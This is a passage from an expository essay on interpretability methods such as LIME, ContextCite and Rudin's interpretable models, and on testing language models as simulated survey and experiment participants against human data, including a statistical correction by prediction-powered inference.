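$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

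Here $x$ is the original text and $z$ is a copy with words missing. The list $z'$ has a one for each word the copy keeps and a zero for each word it lacks. The black box outputs the probability $f(z)$, and $g$ is a candidate from the set $G$ of linear models. The factor $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between copy and original grows, and $\sigma$ sets how fast. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is infinite if $g$ uses more than $K$ words and zero otherwise, which keeps the explanation short.

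LIME can reveal problems in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94% of the test messages right. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On a new collection of web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words was less accurate on the original test (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

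They also tested LIME on simple classifiers that they had trained to use at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words it should find. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them. In another experiment, they trained an image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier. Afterwards 3 did, and 25 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The 2018 survey cites this case as an accidental flaw in training data, but Ribeiro and colleagues built the bad classifier on purpose.

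The method has trouble when words work together. Suppose a model gives the review "not a bad film" an 80% probability of being positive. To keep the arithmetic short, let LIME delete only "not" and "bad" and weight all four versions equally:

| Version | Model's probability of "positive" | Best linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| not a bad film | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| a bad film | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| not a film | 0.15 | 0.425 |
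| a film | 0.50 | 0.225 |

The best fit is a constant of 0.225, plus 0.20 if "not" is present and 0.10 if "bad" is present. It is off by 0.275 in every case. The weight for "bad" averages two opposite effects, since "bad" raises the probability by 0.65 next to "not" and lowers it by 0.45 without it. Anyone who took the weights as the explanation would think "bad" was mildly positive. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input. They suggest estimating how well the fit matches the model and telling the user. They also note that some behaviour cannot be expressed as the presence or absence of parts. Their example is a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". A language model that responds to the order of the words in a question would be a similar case.

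### What deletion does to a prompt

Another problem with the version "not a film" is that hardly anyone would write it. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A model that learned from ordinary text may respond unreliably to such fragments, and LIME treats those responses as data. In the prompt "The study found that", deleting "that" would probably lower the probability of "participants", since "that" is a likely next word after "The study found". LIME would then give "that" a large weight. This weight would accurately describe the effect of the deletion, but it would be useless for deciding whether the model was completing a stored phrase or continuing something that resembled an abstract.

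In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question for as long as a reading-comprehension model kept its answer. For the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the same correct answer when only "did" was left, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who saw the shortened questions scored about 32 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the right answer, compared with 81 for people who saw the full questions. In a question about where the Broncos, a football team, practised for the Super Bowl, "Broncos" ranked as the least important word, though readers need it to know which team the question is about.

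Feng and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model rather than the method. If the model's answer really does not depend on "Broncos", a low score for the word correctly reflects a flaw in the model. They also find a fault in the scores, which changed drastically as minor words were removed. "Advertisement" ranked as the most important word in one version of a question and the least important in the next.

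Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned, but a model's response to a kind of input it never saw in training depends on things like the random numbers from which training started. They propose training models on texts with words removed, so that texts with missing words are no longer unfamiliar. This reduced accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. However, outsiders cannot retrain a closed model, and anyone who retrains an open one ends up explaining a slightly different model.

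Mihaila and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and use a language model to fill each gap in the text with fluent words, sometimes keeping the review's verdict and sometimes trying to reverse it. On three tasks, this method ranked words between 34% and 135% better than LIME, as judged against words that people had marked as important. A method could score well by picking the same words as people even if the classifier had used others, so the experiment measures agreement with people and does not show whether the explanations are faithful to the classifier. The new text may also cause problems, since *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that synthetic inputs can contain patterns that language models respond to, such as signs that a language model wrote them.

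Deletion works better with larger pieces of text, such as whole sentences, because what remains is usually readable. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied LIME's idea to language models that answer questions about a document by removing whole sentences. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. By running the model on only 32 shortened versions, they attributed the answer mainly to two sentences. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each, so a linear explanation was adequate here. They judge such explanations by whether the scores predict the effect of removing other random sets of sentences, which tests faithfulness without relying on human opinion.

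This shows which sentences led to the answer, including ones the model misread, but not what the model did with them. When the model answers from its training instead of the document, no sentence is identified as the source. *From Plausible to Actionable* describes a related difficulty, in which a language model keeps predicting the same sentiment after someone removes every word that expresses it.

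### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should stop using methods like LIME to explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions and should instead use interpretable models, which people can follow directly. Some of the argument's five parts are stronger than others.

The most fundamental requirement is faithfulness to the black box. Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box completely would be a copy of it and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, the user cannot tell whether the present case belongs to the other 10%.

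Even an explanation model that agrees perfectly with the original model's predictions may not explain how the original works. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. In the data Rudin has worked with, race is correlated with both. An explanation model could therefore reproduce most of the predictions with a rule that people are predicted to be arrested because they are black. It would have high fidelity but name a factor that the original model never used. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016 when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would call such a model a "summary of predictions" rather than an explanation.

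This criticism applies only to ProPublica's claim about how COMPAS computes its scores. As Guidotti and colleagues report, ProPublica also found that COMPAS rated black people who did not reoffend as high risk about twice as often as white people who did not reoffend. That finding compares scores with outcomes, so it holds whatever formula COMPAS uses.

With a language model, a researcher can avoid the simplest form of the error by changing one detail at a time. If a tree fitted to the model's pension answers splits on salary, the researcher can raise the salary in the prompt, keep the job the same and see whether the answers change. ProPublica could not do this because it had only a fixed set of scores. But "the model does not use race" has a clear meaning only when the inputs are a list of named columns. The survey describes a program that a London medical school used in the 1970s and 1980s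 to screen applicants. It was not given their ethnicity, but it discriminated on ethnic grounds through their surnames and places of birth. A language model might do the same with a surname in a prompt. Deleting the surname would show that it mattered, but not what the model had inferred from it.

The claim that explanations must be wrong also goes too far, because an explanation can leave things out without being false. "The network keeps a running total" is far shorter than a list of the network's weights and could be true of what they compute. Rudin would probably answer that such a network was interpretable all along. The dispute would then be about whether anyone can find short, true descriptions of large models, and an argument about copies cannot settle that.

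Rudin also objects that explanations often leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that affected a classifier's output. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog, and the map explaining why it might be a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map explaining why it might be a transverse flute. The maps show which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Sentence scores for a language model have the same limitation.

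Two more objections are practical. The first is that COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With a transparent formula, they could see what was missing. With a language model, a user can type the extra fact into the prompt, but nobody can easily tell how much weight the model then gives it. The second objection is human error. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If the people who enter them make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

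### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's remaining objection is to the belief that black boxes predict better. It comes with a striking piece of evidence, a model that fits in a few lines:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
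4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. On that data, the list and COMPAS have similar rates of wrongly predicting an arrest and of failing to predict one. A defendant can check the result in a few seconds and see that it depends only on age, sex and prior offences.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

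$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{person } i \text{ is misclassified by } f\right] + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where $f$ is a rule list, $n$ is the number of people in the training data, the bracket counts as 1 for each person the list gets wrong and 0 otherwise, and the size is the number of if-then rules, here three. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of a rule. At $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose a three-rule list gets 34% of people wrong. Its score is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, and a list of ten rules would beat it only by getting fewer than 27% wrong. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most of them and solved this problem in under a minute.

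COMPAS is a less typical black box than this comparison suggests. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks its documentation shows that it would be interpretable if the company published the formula. The three rules therefore show that a secret formula is unnecessary, but they show less about large neural networks.

Rudin has a more general reason to expect that simple and accurate models exist. A finite dataset often allows many different models to predict almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and hypothesizes that if the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can read. This is plausible, but the existence of so many models also makes it harder to explain one already in use, because good predictions don't show which of the many possible workings it has.

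### Replies in defence of explanations

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept Rudin's description of explanation methods as summary statistics but don't consider this a defect. They compare the methods to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray shows broken bones and a heart monitor shows an irregular rhythm, but neither gives the doctor a general understanding of the patient. They want researchers to name a narrow problem, pick a method that might address it and test whether it does. One of their examples is an image model that may report a tennis racket because it has detected a player. They would also hold interpretable models to the same tests, which is a fair challenge to Rudin, since a readable model isn't necessarily useful to its reader.

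Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can help without replicating a system's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that do not reflect how they reached a judgement, and patients rely on them anyway. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. In one study they cite, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the system highlighted the relevant areas of the X-ray. In another, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. They also cite studies that found no benefit or even harm, and conclude that post-hoc explanations are useful but no "silver bullet".

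Predicting changes is a good test of an explanation, and the one an unfaithful explanation is most likely to fail. Hatherley and colleagues mention a manager who turns down a proposal, citing a lack of money, but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason, but finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, a researcher who misidentifies what a language model responded to will change the wrong thing in the next experiment.

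Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, are as critical of LIME as Rudin is. They imagine Steve, whose loan application a black box rejects. LIME fits a linear model that also rejects Steve, and its weights serve as his explanation. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because a linear model can approximate a nonlinear one near a single applicant but not across all of them. They are also dissatisfied with Rudin's alternative, simple models, because these are hard to build for text and images.

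Their solution distinguishes motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an action. When an appeal court reviews a trial judge's decision, it examines whether the stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the judge. Babic and colleagues would treat AI systems similarly. If a system for allocating donated kidneys is reliable, and there are good moral reasons for how it distributes the benefits and harms, people can trust it without an explanation. They already trust paracetamol this way, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works.

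This argument is persuasive for decisions about kidneys and loans, but justification does not help a scientist who wants to know what caused a model's answer. A good reason for joining a pension scheme may have had nothing to do with why the model recommended it. Of the incomplete problems that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, justification helps with the ethical ones but not with scientific understanding.

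### How far Rudin's remedy reaches

Rudin's advice to replace the black box assumes that someone wants a job done and can choose the tool. A court that needs a risk score can switch to three rules, but a researcher who wants to know whether a particular language model reasons about other people's beliefs cannot switch models, because that model is the subject of the research. The researcher must either explain the existing model or give up the claim about its mechanism, and Rudin's doubts about the faithfulness of explanations still apply in full.

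The claim that readable models lose no accuracy is also weaker for language. Rudin makes it mainly about structured data, where each column already means something, like age or number of offences. The evidence includes work on New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% and the main gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech. One encouraging case for images is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical heads or feathers from its training examples, and is about as accurate as the black boxes it was based on. But sorting pictures into known categories is a much narrower task than continuing any text, so this result is weak evidence about whether a readable language model would be as good, and we would have to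 build one to find out.

In the same paper, Rudin makes a milder suggestion that transfers more easily, which is that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Researchers who use simulated participants could do this voluntarily. They could fit a short rule list or a simple regression to the answers of a few hundred real employees, test it on others and publish its accuracy next to the language model's. If the two did equally well, the language model would have added nothing for that question. The comparison is impossible for a question that nobody has yet asked people, which is when a simulated participant would be most useful and hardest to check.

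## Checking a model against human data

Researchers can test a claim about a model's outputs without examining its internals by putting the same questions to people and to the model and comparing the answers. How much this comparison proves depends mostly on how they score the match and on whether the model could have been exposed to the human results beforehand.

### Rerunning published experiments

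In the largest test of this kind, Cui and colleagues (2025) gave language models the materials from 156 randomly selected experiments in psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But where the human responses showed no significant effect, the models' responses showed one in up to 83% of cases.

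If a single model had both rates, it would find a significant effect about equally often whether or not people had shown one, so its significant results would be no evidence that people show the effect. The models are probably more informative than that, because the rates vary by model and some of the human studies may have missed real effects by testing too few people. Still, the 81% is hard to interpret without the 83%. The models also did worse on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender, where the replication rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42%.

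Models do worse still on interactions, which are effects whose size depends on another factor. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) retested published findings on media effects and reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of interactions. An earlier version of Cui's study, summarised in *The AI interviewer*, recovered 76% of main effects and 47% of interactions. Interactions are also harder to replicate with people, since they need larger samples. This weakness matters because theories about how people decide often predict interactions. For example, if people join a pension because they take a ticked box as advice, the tick should have less effect if they learn it was a printing error.

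*Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated effects with real ones from 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. All 70 were preregistered, meaning that the plans were recorded in advance. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 each experiment's materials and profiles of invented participants, then calculated each effect by comparing the simulated answers across conditions. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of 476 effects. Hullman and colleagues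 cite correlations of roughly 0.85 and 0.5 for the Hewitt and Cui studies together, so the figure for Cui's study would be about 0.5.

The predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to the German newspaper taz, whose article *Der berechenbare Mensch* adds that human forecasters overestimate in the same way. Correlation does not measure this error, since predictions that were exactly double the real effects would still have a correlation of 1 with them. The doubling doesn't matter for choosing the best of ten messages, but it does for planning a study. The number of participants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so a researcher who believed an effect was twice its real size would recruit a quarter of the people required. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower, though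 comparable to those of pooled experts.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found that models matched human data less closely. It rebuilt 12 well-known studies and scored 45 hypotheses that later human research had supported. Ten models simulated the participants under four kinds of instruction, ranging from no description of the participant to a full life story. Where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Of the results in the right direction, 54% showed an effect less than half or more than twice the size of the human one.

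Several of the ten models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, were small and cheap, so stronger models might do better. The kind of experiment probably also explains part of the gap. Ashokkumar and colleagues used survey experiments, in which people mostly read something and give an opinion, whereas Liu and colleagues included games with money at stake. With plain role-play instructions, the average probability that Claude Haiku's conclusions agreed with the human ones was 0.62 in social psychology and 0.26 in the games. Adding a participant's age, gender and occupation improved agreement slightly across the ten models, and also adding a life story made almost no difference on average.

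### Simulating particular people

Digital twins allow a stricter check, because researchers can compare each simulated answer with a known individual's answer. Park and colleagues (2024) built twins of about 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers asked them the same questions again two weeks later and divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. By this measure, the twins scored 85% on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Toubia and colleagues (2025) built twins of 2,058 people from their answers to over 500 questions and reported 88% on the same kind of measure. Yet those twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in the people themselves.

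Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 new studies with Toubia's participants, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article. To score accuracy, they divided the average gap between twin and person by the range of the answer scale and subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also measured the accuracy of the same model given less information, and of random numbers.

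| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive given that random numbers score 0.629. Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts did not significantly improve accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins of people who scored high on a question also scored high, but 0.197 is only about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

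Park's study reported a much higher correlation because it compared a person's answers across questions. A twin can do well on that measure by reproducing common patterns, such as nearly everybody objecting more to theft than to high taxes, without capturing anything about the individual. The twins' estimates of the average answer across all participants were off by 0.352 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as polling ten people. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, which carries the press release for the published version, adds that the twins were more accurate for people with high education and income.

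A simple baseline can predict human responses better than a model. In September 2026, researchers published a test of how well 27 models could predict the reactions of 1,511 Serbian adults to social media posts. The models were right 70.7% of the time, according to Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes*. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 79.3% of the time, since people rarely share or comment on a post. In a follow-up that asked only whether a person would like or dislike the post, the best models beat chance. They scored about 65.5% on a measure that weights likes and dislikes equally, where always guessing "like" scores 50%.

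Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) tested a recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, on public opinion. Pew made simulated twins of several thousand members of its American survey panel, who had all answered a long political questionnaire the year before (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). It gave the twins three surveys at roughly the same time as the real people. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' estimates differed from the human results by 12 percentage points on average, and on about 28% of questions the average difference was more than 15 points.

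Pew found that the twins got some broad patterns right, such as majority support for legal abortion. But their errors were hard to predict. They somewhat overstated worry about healthcare costs and greatly understated worry about electricity prices. When Pew also gave some of the questions to GPT-5.1, that model described a public with more extreme opinions than Americans hold, while Opus described a more moderate one. A researcher who had checked only one model would have learned little about the direction of the other's errors.

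### A model trained on experiments

Centaur is an ambitious attempt to make a model match human behaviour more closely through training. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. They wrote that Centaur could "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

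Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants and whole experiments left out of its training, using the probability it gave to the choices people actually made. The score for one choice is the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. If Centaur gave 80% to the option a participant took, the score is −ln 0.8 = 0.22, and if it gave 50%, the score is 0.69. In many experiments people make a long series of choices, and a model given the real choices so far can predict the next one fairly well just by relying on people's tendency to repeat themselves. So Binz and colleagues also had Centaur generate entire runs from only its own earlier choices, and compared the distribution of those runs with the human ones. This test is harder because a model that misrepresents how people learn will drift away from human behavior over many trials.

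*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) summarises a reply by Bowers and colleagues, who doubt that Centaur will contribute to a theory of the mind. They object that nobody had given Centaur difficult tests and that human limitations do not constrain it, so it might remember a list that no person could. They also think it is unclear how anyone would extract a theory from it. This last objection would hold even if Centaur predicted human choices perfectly, because training it on those choices did not make its weights readable.

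### Leakage, narrow answers and wording

The memorization problem raised earlier, that the test material may have been in a model's training data, is usually called leakage. Of the 53 studies reviewed, only the working paper by Hewitt and colleagues both used new scenarios and compared the model's predictions with human forecasts. The later version found that GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with the results of experiments that nobody had published or posted by the end of its training, which is good evidence that it was not just repeating memorized results.

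Leakage does not guarantee that a model will match human data either. Liu and colleagues used studies that almost certainly appear many times in the training data of any large model, such as the framing experiment of Tversky and Kahneman (1981). People in that experiment preferred a certain option when the text described the outcomes as gains, and a gamble when it described the same outcomes as losses. When the models played participants, they often chose the certain option both times.

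Researchers can avoid leakage by studying only what happened after a model's training ended, but then the model may not know enough about the events that shaped people's answers. In Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), approval of President Trump among real Americans was 37% in January 2026 and 34% in April, while approval among the simulated twins was 46% both times. Pew had last measured approval that high in February 2025.

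Simulated answers also vary too little. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98% of the twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, 56 points above the real share. Among Americans, 23% think abortion should be legal in all cases and 11% think it should be illegal in all cases, compared with 13% and 0% of the twins. On nearly half of all questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose.

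If a model's answers vary less than people's, the model can show significant effects where people show none. Suppose two groups of 50 people rate their interest in a pension scheme from 1 to 7. The averages are 4.0 and 4.5, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The effect is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 standard deviations, and the difference is 1.7 times its standard error, which is not significant by the usual test. Now suppose a model gives the same averages, but its answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The effect becomes one standard deviation, and the difference is five times its standard error, which is highly significant. This may account for some of the 83% in Cui's study.

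Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more random, but this is only a partial fix for their lack of variation. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that high temperatures made more of the answers unusable, while low temperatures produced almost no variation and inflated the effects. It also found no substantial difference between small open models and GPT-4o.

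Wording is the remaining difficulty. Dillion and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few letters or words in each to give it a different meaning. In one, a person who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94, clearly immoral, to 0.48, about neutral, while GPT-4's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. When a person closed the elevator door on an elderly mosquito instead of an elderly neighbour, people's rating rose from −2.36 to 1.22, and GPT-4's only from −3.47 to −3.28.

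GPT-4 did not fail every time. Its ratings for breaking a wounded soldier's hand and for taking it differed by about as much as people's did. It is also an old model, and a current one may well rate a shave as harmless. The design is worth keeping whatever newer models do, because ratings that follow meaning should move as people's do, while ratings that follow familiar strings of words should hardly move. The original 464 scenarios could not distinguish between these explanations, however high the correlation was.

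Simulations in which models play out social situations are also sensitive to wording. *Bias Cascade* (2026) found that success in reproducing human effects depended on the choice of model and on small changes to the prompt. Adding more simulated people or background information made no significant difference. More simulated people don't help because asking a biased model more often only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

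### How accurate answers can give the wrong effect

A model can predict nearly every individual correctly and still get the effect of an experiment wrong. Suppose a model predicts what each of the 600 people in the pension study will do, and is correct for 90% of the people on each form. In the human data, 80% joined when the box was ticked and 55% when it was empty, an effect of 25 points. If all the model's errors on the ticked form are people wrongly predicted to join, and all its errors on the empty form are people wrongly predicted not to join, its predicted rates are 90% and 45%, an effect of 45 points. If the errors are reversed, the rates are 70% and 65%, an effect of 5 points. In both cases the overall share of predicted joiners is 67.5%, the same as in the human data.

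What matters is whether the errors go along with the thing under study. When a researcher uses a regression to estimate the effect of some factor $Z$, here the tick, on the answers, and the model's answers contain errors $\varepsilon$, the estimate is off by

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

For a factor with two values, this is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. In the example, it is 10 − (−10) = 20 points, which changes 25 to 45.

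Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a regression using labels that were 90% accurate gave an estimate that was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95 out of 100 repeated studies, contained it in only about 40. A larger sample would make this worse, because the intervals would narrow around the wrong number.

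Hullman and colleagues also set out two conditions under which, according to Ludwig and colleagues (2025), researchers may simply put a model's answers in place of people's:

- **No training leakage.** The model must not have trained on the scenarios in the study or on the wider set to which the researcher wants to generalise.
- **Preserved identification.** Every average that the analysis depends on must come out the same with the model's answers as with people's. To estimate a mean $\mu$, for instance, researchers rely on the fact that human answers deviate from $\mu$ by zero on average, and the model's answers must do so around the same $\mu$.

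Neither condition implies the other. For example, a model with no leakage can still make errors that correlate with the tick. Researchers can show that a model has no leakage if its training data is open. The other condition is much harder to show, because checking it for a new question requires the human answers to that question. Hullman and colleagues remark that a researcher who could be confident that this condition held would no longer need the simulation.

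### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

Statistical correction is the best reply to Lin's objection that a simulation loses its purpose if it has to be checked against people. It uses a small human sample to remove the model's bias, and the model's many inexpensive answers make the estimate more precise than the human sample alone would.

One such method is prediction-powered inference. The researcher asks $n$ people, has the model predict the answers of the same $n$ people, and also has it predict the answers of a much larger number $N$ of others from the same population. For an average, the estimate is

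$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_n - \lambda\,(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N)$$

Here $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average of the $n$ people's real answers, $\bar{f}_n$ is the average of the model's predictions for those people, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the average of its predictions for the $N$ others. The model predicts each person's answer from their profile, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model gets.

Suppose a company wants to know how many of its employees would join if the box were ticked by default. It asks 200 of them, and 76% say they would. The model predicts 70% from the profiles of the same 200 and 74% from the profiles of 10,000 other employees. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is 0.76 − (0.70 − 0.74) = 0.80. Judging by their profiles, the 200 were slightly less keen than the workforce as a whole, so the estimate is 4 points higher than the survey figure. The model was 6 points too low on the 200, but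 this error cancels in the subtraction if the model is also about 6 points too low on everyone else.

The method sets $\lambda$ based on how closely predictions follow real answers among the 200. If they are unrelated, $\lambda$ goes to zero and the estimate uses the survey alone. If their correlation is 0.35 and predictions vary about as much as real answers, $\lambda$ is also close to 0.35, and the estimate is 0.76 + 0.35 × 0.04, or about 77.4%. Giving the model full weight ($\lambda = 1$) would make this estimate less precise than the survey alone. When predictions vary as much as real answers, full weight improves precision only if the correlation is above about one half.

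For an average with the best $\lambda$, the combined data are worth as much as a human sample of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and real answers across people. For the company, $\rho = 0.35$ gives 227. Its 10,000 simulated employees have added the equivalent of 27 real ones, and the margin of error falls from 5.9 to 5.6 points.

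Gains in practice have been about this modest. Broska and colleagues (2025) combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and according to Hullman and colleagues, the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. It therefore took at least 78 simulated decisions to replace one human decision. Simulation at that rate saves money only if a simulated answer costs less than 1/78 as much as a human one, which is likely for a small model but not guaranteed. For its largest survey, Pew ran Opus 4.6 on only a subsample because running it on everyone was too expensive.

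By this formula, if the correlation is 0.2, as Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, an unlimited supply of simulated answers would add only about 4% to the human sample. Doubling the sample would take a correlation of about 0.7. In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the work with Broska and others, Jessica Hullman doubts that psychology studies will often reach that level, because people's behaviour is noisy and hard to predict. The same person may answer the same question differently a few weeks later.

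Prediction-powered inference does not require the model's predictions to be accurate or unbiased. It does require that the human sample was not used to train the model, and that the 200 and the 10,000 come from the same population. Its guarantee also holds only on average and for large samples, so a single small study can still go wrong. Within these limits, it can support a claim about the outputs of an entirely opaque model. But it always needs people to answer the actual question, so it cannot help with a question nobody has been asked. It would also work just as well with any other predictor, including a short regression on age and salary, so its success is not evidence of how the model or the people arrived at their answers.

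### Comparing activations with brain recordings

Some researchers have looked for a shared process by comparing a model's activations with recordings of the brain. Binz and colleagues did this for Centaur with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue while a person lies in a scanner. In comparisons of this kind, the model processes the same text as the person, and researchers record its activations $a_1, a_2, \dots$ at some layer. They then fit a regression for each block $v$:

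$$\hat{y}_v = b_v + \sum_{j} w_{vj}\, a_j$$

Here $\hat{y}_v$ is the predicted signal, and the regression chooses the constant $b_v$ and the weights $w_{vj}$ to fit the recordings. A layer may have thousands of activations and a scanning session only a few hundred measurements, so a regression could fit almost any signal in its training data. Researchers therefore test the weights on held-out recordings and report the correlation between predicted and real signals. Hullman and colleagues report that Centaur's activations predicted the recordings consistently better than the activations of the Llama model it was built from, and that Binz and colleagues took this as a sign that training on human choices had helped Centaur generalise.

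A good fit on held-out data shows that the activations and the brain signal vary together, but many things could cause this. Both respond to the same text, and a brain signal that rose with the length of a question or the amount of money at stake would be easy to predict from any model that encoded length or money. Training a model on people's choices could lead it to encode whatever usually affects those choices, which would improve the fit even if the model combined the information in a way that no brain does.

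For example, suppose people solved one of the earlier nested sums, 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), in a scanner, and activity in some region rose with the number of open brackets. A network that solves each bracket as it closes has to keep track of the brackets, and so does one that keeps a running total, because it needs to know when to flip a sign. Researchers could predict the region's activity from either network, even though at most one of them could be solving the sum as people do. The regression makes this worse because it can weight the activations in any way, so its prediction may rely on activations that play little part in the network's own answer.

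A more informative comparison would use moments when the two procedures hold different numbers, such as −1 and 6 just after the 3. If recordings from people matched one procedure's numbers across many sums and not the other's, that would be evidence about which procedure people use. fMRI may be too slow and coarse to detect such numbers, so a failure to find either would prove little. Even a match wouldn't show whether people use the number or merely have it in mind. Researchers could test that only with an experiment on the people themselves.

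## Explanations in words: stated reasons and translated activations

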